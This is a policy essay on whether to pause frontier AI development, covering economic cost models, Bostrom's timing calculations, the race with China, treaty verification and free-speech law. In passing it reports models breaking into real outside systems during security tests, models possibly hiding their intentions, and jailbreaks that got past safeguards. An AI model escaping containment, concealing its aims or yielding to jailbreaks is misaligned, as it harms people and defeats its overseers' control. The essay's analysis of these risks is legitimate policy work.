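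Suppose frontier AI would add half a percentage point a year to American growth. A one-year pause would then leave the economy about 0.5 per cent smaller in each later year than it would otherwise have been, or roughly $150 billion a year in an economy of $30 trillion. A rich country can survive that economic loss, but opponents of a pause also make the more serious charge that people will die because of the delay.

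### Peltzman and the missing drugs

The classic evidence comes from American drug approval. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe deformities in babies, Congress began requiring proof that a drug worked. The economist Sam Peltzman published a study of this requirement in 1973. An average of about 42 drugs with a new active ingredient reached the American market each year from 1951 to 1962, compared with 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

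Those 26 missing drugs a year would be no loss if they were useless. To find out, Peltzman looked at sales before the law changed. If doctors had been believing exaggerated claims, demand for a new drug should have dropped over its first four years as they learned the truth. It hardly dropped, so he concluded there had been little waste for the law to prevent. According to the political scientist David Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), Peltzman estimated that consumers gained about $100 million a year by avoiding ineffective drugs. He estimated that they lost $300 million to $400 million because they had fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million because companies competed less.

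Seidman described the method as resting on "a long chain of assumptions", and his account of the drug market suggests that one of them is weak. Doctors choose prescription drugs but do not pay for them or take them. They rely heavily on what the manufacturer tells them, and they learn little from experience without large controlled trials. Steady sales may therefore mean only that doctors never found out whether the drugs worked. Several other countries also had fewer new drugs during the 1960s, so the law probably caused only part of the American decline.

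Peltzman's treatment of safety was weaker still. He compared the harm from occasional disasters like thalidomide with the harm from delaying major cures, but nobody knew how often either would happen. Free-market writers have since gone further. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who call the 1962 law a second and worse tragedy that would have done little or nothing to prevent the first. They have a point about the law's requirement that drugs be proven effective, since an official had already kept thalidomide off the American market on safety grounds. But Seidman notes that about 20,000 Americans took it anyway, in loosely supervised "experimental" use, and the 1962 law tightened control over such experiments.

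Better evidence comes from 2020. Casey Mulligan, in *Peltzman Revisited*, found that faster approval of Covid-19 vaccines had "unprecedented net benefits". The vaccines still went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so this supports speeding up approval rather than removing the approval requirement. Congress and the Food and Drug Administration have created several faster routes to approval since Peltzman wrote. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of the approved products used a special designation or an expedited route.

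An official who approves a harmful product will be blamed by its victims, but nobody can name the patients who died because a drug arrived late or never. Regulators therefore tend to be too slow, and an AI agency would face the same temptation to delay. But the size of Peltzman's estimate does not apply to AI, because he weighed missing cures against disasters that a country can survive.

The right amount of caution also depends on who bears the risk. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, a 2026 paper, points out that the usual statistical standard accepts a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that does nothing. For pancreatic cancer, a calculation that also weighs the risk of rejecting a drug that works would accept about 24 to 28 per cent, because a useless drug harms a dying patient far less than missing a cure does.

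### Humanity as a patient

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to everyone alive. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that remained under control might cure the diseases that kill them, as well as ageing, so not building it is also dangerous.

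His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then increases expected lifespan if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

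which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These startling figures bear on a permanent ban, such as the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. They say little about a pause, which delays the benefits without giving them up. For that, Bostrom has a second model, in which safety research gradually reduces the risk while people wait. If the launch happens after t years, a person can expect to live for

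40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − risk at launch) × 1,400

more years. The first part is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the long life that would follow.

### The break-even point for one year

Suppose the risk of catastrophe today is 20 per cent. Launching now gives each person an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years of life. Launching a year later at the same risk gives about 1,093 years, because some people die while waiting. The pause therefore reduces each person's expected life by about 27 years. Each percentage point of risk that the pause removes adds back nearly 14 years, so the pause must reduce the risk by about two points, from 20 to 18 per cent, to break even.

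That result depends on several assumptions, and changing one of them at a time gives very different answers.

| Assumption (starting risk 20 per cent) | Cut in risk that repays a one-year pause |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model | 2.0 percentage points |
| People value future years 3 per cent less for each year they must wait | 1.4 points |
| People die at today's actual rate | 0.5 points |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years of life | 0.3 points |
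| Only humanity's survival counts, and other dangers threaten it with a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year | 0.08 points |

The row on actual death rates corrects a simplification in Bostrom's basic model, which gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. If people have an average of 40 years left, the model implies that 2.5 per cent of them, or about 200 million, die annually. The real figure is 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, roughly 0.76 per cent of the world's population. Most people who have 40 years left will not die next year, so far fewer people would die during a short pause than the basic model implies.

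The starting risk also matters. In the basic model, if the risk is 5 per cent, a one-year pause must remove nearly half of it to break even. If the risk is below about 2.4 per cent, even making AI perfectly safe would not be enough. People who disagree about how likely catastrophe is can therefore all do the sum correctly and still disagree about the policy.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best length for a delay depends heavily on how much each year of extra safety work reduces the risk, which nobody knows. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months in the basic model, 2.6 years if people discount the future at 3 per cent, and zero if they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good. If safety work instead halves the risk each year, the best delay is between about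 two and two and a half years in all three versions, so it is more useful to argue about the pace of safety research than about the value of a 1,400-year life.

### What the model leaves out

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. In 2003 he had counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On that view, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in a billion.

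Even someone who cares only about humanity's long-term future has some reason to avoid delay, because a war or an engineered pandemic could end that future during the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these background dangers against the danger from AI. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. The last row of the table uses the same idea, and there a one-year pause has to achieve very little to be worthwhile. Counting future generations therefore greatly strengthens the case for a short pause, though it does not justify waiting once safety research has stopped making progress.

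The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the model also leaves out what living people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom's own discussion gives this objection some support by showing that people's interests conflict. An 85-year-old with heart failure has much more to gain from an early launch than a healthy child does. Unlike surgery, which each patient can refuse, launching superintelligence would also affect people who had not consented.

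Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any policy, and they weigh less heavily against pausing than the surgery comparison suggests. He expects safety research to speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then wait, perhaps for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. This is an argument against pausing too early, and it assumes that someone will recognise the right moment and be able to stop.

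### Safety research without new models

These calculations all assume that a pause reduces the risk, but Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could have bad effects. For example, work could move to less careful countries, or to secret military programmes if the law exempted national security, and calls for a pause could provoke a political backlash. He assigns no probabilities to these effects. Many involve a badly designed pause, which may be the kind that governments enact.

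The AI researcher Nora Belrose made an influential argument that a pause could make AI less safe in 2023, when campaigners wanted to stop the training of models more powerful than GPT-4. Alignment research improves through trial and error, and Belrose argued that a pause would confine this work to models that were already fairly well behaved, so researchers would learn little about dangerous ones.

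She also pointed out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and worked mainly on theory. She thought much of that theory had turned out to be useless or misleading. The most practical method, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer, came into wide use with capable language models.

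Belrose was probably right that researchers need capable models, but they already have them. The models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, and their developers cannot yet explain or control all of their behaviour. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic judged some of its models' conduct misaligned. Researchers could spend a year studying such faults without running out of work. A pause could also free people and chips for this work, as long as the companies did not lay off the staff or move them to products.

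Her objection grows stronger the longer a pause lasts, because researchers will eventually have learned most of what they can from today's models. It also applies more to a ban on training, which would prevent researchers from studying the next model, than to a licence required only for release, which would let them study it for as long as they like.

### The jump when a pause ends

Belrose's other main worry was a sudden jump in capability after a pause. If companies cannot train larger models but chips keep improving, the first model after the pause could be much more capable than the last one before it. People in the field call this stored-up potential an overhang. Sudden jumps are dangerous because developers have less chance to find faults in a slightly weaker model first, and society has less time to adapt.

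The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. Belrose cited a trend in which the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. Better training methods also add to the jump. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given standard in image recognition halved about every nine months. If both trends continued, a developer with an unchanged budget could do the equivalent of about 3.3 times as much training after one year, and more than 100,000 times as much after ten years.

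For comparison, GPT-4 took about 60 times as many operations to train as GPT-3. A one-year overhang would therefore be much smaller than that step, although companies that had kept buying chips could add to it. Unless the pause sped up research, the model that came after it would be no more capable than the one companies would have built by that date without a pause. But the world would lose the practice it would have had with the models in between.

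A law could also limit the jump by raising the compute threshold in steps instead of removing it all at once, though Belrose doubted that politicians would follow a careful schedule. The data-centre moratorium would leave less of an overhang than a training pause, since companies could not build sites for the new chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports a pause, favours capping the computing power companies use for AI research, which would also slow the discovery of better methods.

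### Temporary measures that become permanent

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, was unsure in 2023 whether a short pause would do more good than harm. He was more worried that it would not stay short. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance of open-ended restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

Barnett's best example of a pause that became permanent is German nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium, which became part of a plan to close every reactor in the country. Other moratoriums have ended, such as the one biologists agreed to in 1974 on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They soon resumed the experiments under safety rules. Barnett thought AI would be more like the German case because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe, especially if it might hide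 its intentions, so a government that waits for proof may wait for decades.

Bostrom adds a psychological reason. When the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are still distant, so people will be tempted to wait a little longer, and they may be tempted again when the next date comes.

With a starting risk of 20 per cent, a ten-year pause is not worthwhile in Bostrom's basic model even if it eliminates the risk. At today's actual death rate, the pause has to cut the risk by about 5.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If only humanity's survival counts, a cut of 0.8 points is enough.

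The obvious remedy is an expiry date, so that legislators must vote to continue the pause rather than to end it. Neither of the Sanders bills has one, so Barnett's warning applies to both. Supporters can reply that a pause should last as long as the danger does, and that extinction, unlike a pause, cannot be reversed. That reply is persuasive if the danger is as great as they believe, but in making it they concede that the pause may not be temporary.

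### Defenders, attackers and the summer of 2026

Londoño argues that a pause would weaken defences against cyberattacks. Attackers can make up for a weaker model with more people and more time, so defenders need frontier models to find weaknesses first. If development stopped, attackers would gradually catch up.

Attackers would catch up if the pause did not bind them, and foreign governments and criminals might well ignore it. But defenders would keep the models they already had, and could use the time to repair the flaws those models found. Models of a given ability can find only so many flaws in a piece of software, whereas each more capable model may find new ones before hospitals and water companies have fixed the old ones. Companies can also give defenders a new model before anyone else, and a licence for public release could allow this. Londoño's point therefore counts more against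 a long halt to training than against such a licence.

Londoño was replying to Sanders's letter about incidents that summer in which models entered real outside systems during security tests. Fortune (2026) reported that these incidents prompted the employees' petition for a way to slow AI down, and that the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Sanders and Londoño draw opposite lessons from the incidents because they make different predictions. Sanders concludes that companies cannot reliably contain the models they have, so they should not build more capable ones. Londoño thinks testers can do better next time because they now know which precautions failed. That is reasonable if the next failure will also be small enough to learn from, while Sanders's view is reasonable if the models are improving faster than the precautions. The incidents can't show which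 prediction is right, although it should worry both of them that experienced testers were surprised.

They disagree in the same way about the Stanford viruses, which Sanders had cited as a danger. The viruses attack bacteria and might save lives. But a working virus designed with AI shows that the method works, and someone else might apply it to viruses that infect people.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

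In November 2026 Anthropic tried a small pause of its own. It put off pretraining its next model until at least January, as Avery Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters from theft, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

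The AI Futures Project estimated that pausing Anthropic's big training run would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Eli Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The effect is small because Anthropic can keep improving its methods through other research while the training run waits. Lifland's group wants a much longer, internationally agreed slowdown, and a low estimate suits its case that voluntary steps are not enough.

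Another of Amodei's measures may matter more. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued while AI took over more and more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

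Anthropic's six weeks look worthwhile by Bostrom's calculation. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, a three-day delay is justified in his basic model if it lowers the risk by about one chance in 6,000, and better protection against theft could plausibly do that. But the estimate is a problem for anyone who wants to halt only the largest training runs, as the 2023 letter proposed. If companies can continue the rest of their research, such a pause may do less harm than its opponents fear and gain much less time than its supporters hope.

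## Would slowing down at home hand the lead to China?

Anthropic could afford a six-week delay partly because no Chinese company was close enough to overtake it in that time. A longer halt ordered by Congress would bind American companies and leave Chinese ones free to carry on. Many opponents think this alone settles the matter. Their argument often takes up a single sentence, but it depends on three premises:

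1. Chinese developers could catch up while American ones waited.
2. China would not slow down as well.
3. Coming second would be worse than the dangers of going fast.

The argument fails if any of these is false.

### Who makes the argument, and who distrusts it

According to Kahn, Sacks wrote in August 2026 that a federal AI agency would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which he said would not adopt the same constraints. Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all in a 2023 essay. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones, Thierer of the R Street Institute warned against burdening American developers.

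Business groups were warning that regulation would help China before anyone proposed to license AI. The American Edge Project, a Facebook-funded advocacy group, made that argument against antitrust bills aimed at big technology companies. That history is a reason to check the argument's premises, though it doesn't make them false. Some supporters of regulation also accept much of the argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

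Some libertarians are wary of the argument because it can justify almost any use of state power. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew during wars and depressions and never shrank back to its old size. In *Questioning Industrial Policy* (2021), Scott Lincicome and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute rejected the Chinese threat as a reason for American industrial policy. Their wariness gained some support in June 2026, when the White House used export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreign rivals, to decide who could use an American company's models.

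### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best public evidence comes from open-weight models, because the strongest of them are Chinese and anyone can test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each model's score on a set of benchmarks and found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

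Other measures give a longer gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* rated the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, as good at hacking as closed models had been six to seven months earlier. StanislavKrym quoted Amodei as writing that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

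These figures could be wrong in either direction. American companies have private models that may have reached the same scores earlier, which would make the true lead longer. But Chinese companies have also begun to keep some of their best models private, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. Their open-weight models may therefore understate what China can do.

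### Three pauses against three gaps

If American developers make no progress during a pause of P months while Chinese developers work at a fraction s of their usual speed, an American lead of G months becomes G − sP months. The table uses leads of 3 months (Raschka's measure), 6.5 months (Barry's) and 12 months (the top of Amodei's range).

| Lead at the start | Chinese speed | After six weeks | After six months | After two years |
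|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Full | 1.6 months ahead | 3 months behind | 21 months behind |
| 3 months | Half | 2.3 months ahead | Level | 9 months behind |
| 6.5 months | Full | 5.1 months ahead | 0.5 months ahead | 17.5 months behind |
| 6.5 months | Half | 5.8 months ahead | 3.5 months ahead | 5.5 months behind |
| 12 months | Full | 10.6 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months behind |
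| 12 months | Half | 11.3 months ahead | 9 months ahead | Level |

The US keeps its lead in every row of the table if it pauses for six weeks. With a six-month pause it risks losing the lead, and with a two-year pause it loses the lead in every row except the last, where China only draws level. The Sanders-Casar pause would last until a new cabinet department was fully staffed, which could easily take more than a year, so the China argument is a serious objection to that bill.

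A real pause would probably reduce the lead by less than the table suggests, because companies could continue other research unless the law stopped that too. Anthropic has continued other research during its delay.

### Would the followers slow down too?

Chinese developers stay close with far fewer chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling equipment on the roofs to estimate how much power the computers could use, and then how many chips there were. They estimated that the site could do the work of about 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000), the H100 being an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard measure. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only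 about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Two sites can't represent two countries, but broader figures support the same conclusion. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s at Cottier and Bye's conversion rate. OpenAI alone has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. This comparison leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented abroad.

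China lacks chips more than it lacks data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United States. The chip shortage will probably last for years, because China also makes too little of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese factories will supply in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

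Anthropic says Chinese companies keep up partly through talent, but also through loopholes in American export controls and through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. If this explanation is right, a pause would slow the Chinese companies too. Once they had matched the last American model, they would have nothing better to copy and would have to find new methods through experiments that use a lot of chips. The half-speed rows in the table are therefore plausible, especially for a long pause.

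Chip exports could undo this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does about as many operations a second as an H100, so the sale would provide as much computing power as about 37 sites like the one in Inner Mongolia. Anyone who opposes a six-week pause because of China should worry much more about such a sale. Sacks has defended selling China some advanced chips, arguing that a ban helps Huawei. The data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose would forbid such exports, so it would slow China too, though less than it would slow the United States.

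### What China requires of its own companies

Kahn replies to Sacks that some Chinese AI laws are already stricter than American ones, such as those on identifying AI-generated content. China also has something close to a licence. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. This is formally registration, but in practice officials test the model and the company waits for them to accept the filing. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until the end of August, after the regulator cleared it. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

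A technical standard from February 2024 set out how companies should do the assessment. They needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of questions it was not supposed to answer, and to answer nearly all of a second list of harmless but sensitive questions. The standard named 31 risks, starting with threats to state power and the socialist system, followed by others such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial wrongdoing.

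Unlike the American proposals, these rules do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so they put no limit on training. They also deal mostly with a model's output, whereas Anthropic's framework deals with what the model can do. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested Zhipu's model for Anthropic and got past its safeguards with simple tricks between 64 and 100 per cent of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The model was then about five months behind Claude Mythos Preview in its ability to build cyberattacks, and anyone could download it.

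China's experience is decent evidence that a country can require approval before release and stay within months of the frontier. It doesn't show that officials can test for catastrophic risks, because Chinese officials have mostly been testing for other things.

### Would China agree to slow down?

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use and are not aiming to build artificial general intelligence first. People who describe a race with China usually assume that Beijing does have that aim. But Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government, and a government can change its mind when it sees what a rival has built.

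China has been more willing than the Trump administration to discuss limits publicly. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Xi Jinping said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatened humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), but none of these steps commits China to train fewer or smaller models.

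China's self-interest could lead it to accept or reject an agreement to limit AI development. It is short of chips, so it could benefit from an agreement that stops the United States from using its advantage. But the same agreement could look like a way to make the American lead permanent, particularly if export controls stayed in force. Amodei wants to coordinate with China and keep the controls, but Chinese negotiators would probably ask for them to be eased in return for accepting any limit.

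### Is second place worse than the risks of speed?

Anthropic argues that advanced AI would strengthen an authoritarian government's armed forces and let it carry out surveillance and repression with fewer enforcers. Its best example of how much a few months' lead can matter is Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to the model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a model as good. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used those flaws to break into American infrastructure.

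Losing the lead might also increase the risk that a pause is meant to reduce. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

Critics of this view mostly attack its vagueness. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the rivalry to a belief that whoever reaches something like general intelligence first wins. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities the lead is in, how large it is and how it would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks why anyone assumes the United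 States would still control an AI powerful enough to make these factors irrelevant. There would be no benefit to building such an AI first if nobody could control it.

Both sides are weighing one risk against another. A pause is worthwhile if

(cut in the risk of catastrophe) × (harm of catastrophe) > (rise in the chance of losing the lead) × (harm of losing it).

Suppose a pause makes China 20 percentage points more likely to take the lead. If a Chinese lead would be a tenth as bad as an AI catastrophe, the pause is worth it only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 2 points. If a Chinese lead would be half as bad, the threshold rises to 10 points, and few short pauses could cut the risk by that much.

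### Negotiating a joint pause

Most serious supporters of a long pause want China to take part. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would require many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He proposes that the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research, but as slowly as they could without losing the race.

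Pausing before China agrees to do the same is risky when the US lead is so short. The United States and Russia took about a year to negotiate the New START nuclear treaty, even with decades of experience in arms control. If China kept developing AI at full speed, a year-long US pause would erase a lead of 3 or 6.5 months before the two countries signed an agreement. Anthropic would rather negotiate from strength, and thinks that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A pause that began only after both countries signed would protect the lead, but it wouldn't reduce the danger from AI development in the meantime.

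Britain has proposed something more modest. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that it would use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These principles would not limit training, so governments could sign without slowing down. The independent checks could still be useful practice for a stricter agreement.

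### What inspectors would have to check

A limit on training would mean little unless each country could check that the other was obeying it. Researchers have mostly proposed to do this through chips, which only a few factories can make. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, describes one method:

- Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that they know who owns them.
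- Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is training.
- The developer keeps a log of how it trained the model.
- Inspectors examine a sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training, to see whether the log matches the fingerprints.

A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes much further. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

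Satellite monitoring would not be enough, so inspectors would have to enter the data centers. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so about 3,200 of them, drawing about 4.5 megawatts, could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, the Sanders-Casar threshold, in three months. Cottier and Bye's estimate for the Inner Mongolia site alone has a range more than 100,000 H100s wide, so a run of that size could easily go undetected there. Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from other uses of the chips, since most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI.

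Existing records of China's computing capacity are a poor starting point for verifying a commitment to slow down. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its chips without a scheme that requires sellers to identify their customers. Counting chips would also miss improvements in training methods. Amodei regards embedded evaluators, like the METR staff at Anthropic, as the key to verifying any commitment, but China would have to admit them too.

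Negotiators could start by limiting the activities that are easiest to detect. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. An AI agreement could likewise limit only the largest training runs, which would be much harder to hide than a run of 10²⁵ operations because they need far more chips and power.

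### Cheating and enforcement

Sceptics doubt that an AI treaty would hold. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, from the Free Beacon, a conservative news site, says there were five recognised nuclear powers at the time of the Nonproliferation Treaty and that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since. It credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with persuading allies not to build their own. It also argues that an AI agreement would come too late, because Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites.

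The nuclear record is better than this suggests. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Only four countries have built nuclear weapons besides the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a bomb. The point about open-weight models is stronger, because a treaty couldn't recall models already released and could only prevent the release of more capable ones.

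Biological weapons are a more worrying precedent. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret programme, partly in institutes that looked civilian. As in biology, the same AI laboratory can do permitted and forbidden work, but training a frontier model, unlike growing bacteria, takes large numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity.

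Even good inspectors would need time to catch a violation of a joint pause, and no court could force China or the United States to comply, so the practical penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed development. A country that cheated would gain at most the months it had worked undetected. The United States could therefore risk an agreement if its lead exceeded the time needed to discover a breach. Inspections every three months would barely be enough with a lead of 93 days, but a lead of a year would let American negotiators tolerate slower inspections and a few mistakes. This gives supporters of a joint pause a reason to want strict export controls until China signs.

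## Do licences and pauses threaten free speech and other liberties?

A joint pause with China would put inspectors into American data centres as well as Chinese ones. Some civil libertarians would object to that even if the inspectors caught every cheat and the pause cost nothing. They fear that officials with the power to stop a model's release will use it to control what people say and read, and that enforcing a limit on computing would require watching the people who own computers.

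### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government ban on expression before it happens. American courts treat it as worse than punishment afterwards, partly because the public never sees what the censor stopped and can't judge whether the censor was right. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would damage national security.

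The rule has exceptions. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court allowed states to make cinemas submit films to a censor, but only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film, and carried the burden of proof there. By contrast, a company seeking a charter from the department that Sanders and Casar propose would have to wait until officials said yes. If releasing a model counts as speech, that requirement raises a serious constitutional problem.

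### Bernstein's encryption program

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the instructions that programmers write and read. The State Department, which classed encryption software as a munition, told him he needed an export licence because foreigners could read anything he posted online, and he sued.

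In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no review in court.

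The Bernstein case is a weaker precedent for AI than its fame and apparent similarity suggest. The judges said they were not deciding that all software is expressive, and the court later withdrew their opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, which gave Bernstein a win in practice, but the rehearing never took place, so the case left no binding ruling.

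Later courts have mostly agreed that source code is speech but allowed governments to restrict what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The order targeted the program's function, so the court applied "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a rule to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A rule that targets a message usually faces "strict scrutiny". The government must then show a compelling interest and use the narrowest means that would work, and it usually loses.

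A frontier model has source code too, and a paper about how to train one is plainly speech. The parameters are harder to classify because nobody wrote them or can read them. Bernstein's argument about explaining ideas therefore fits them badly, and a court might well see them as closer to the DVD program.

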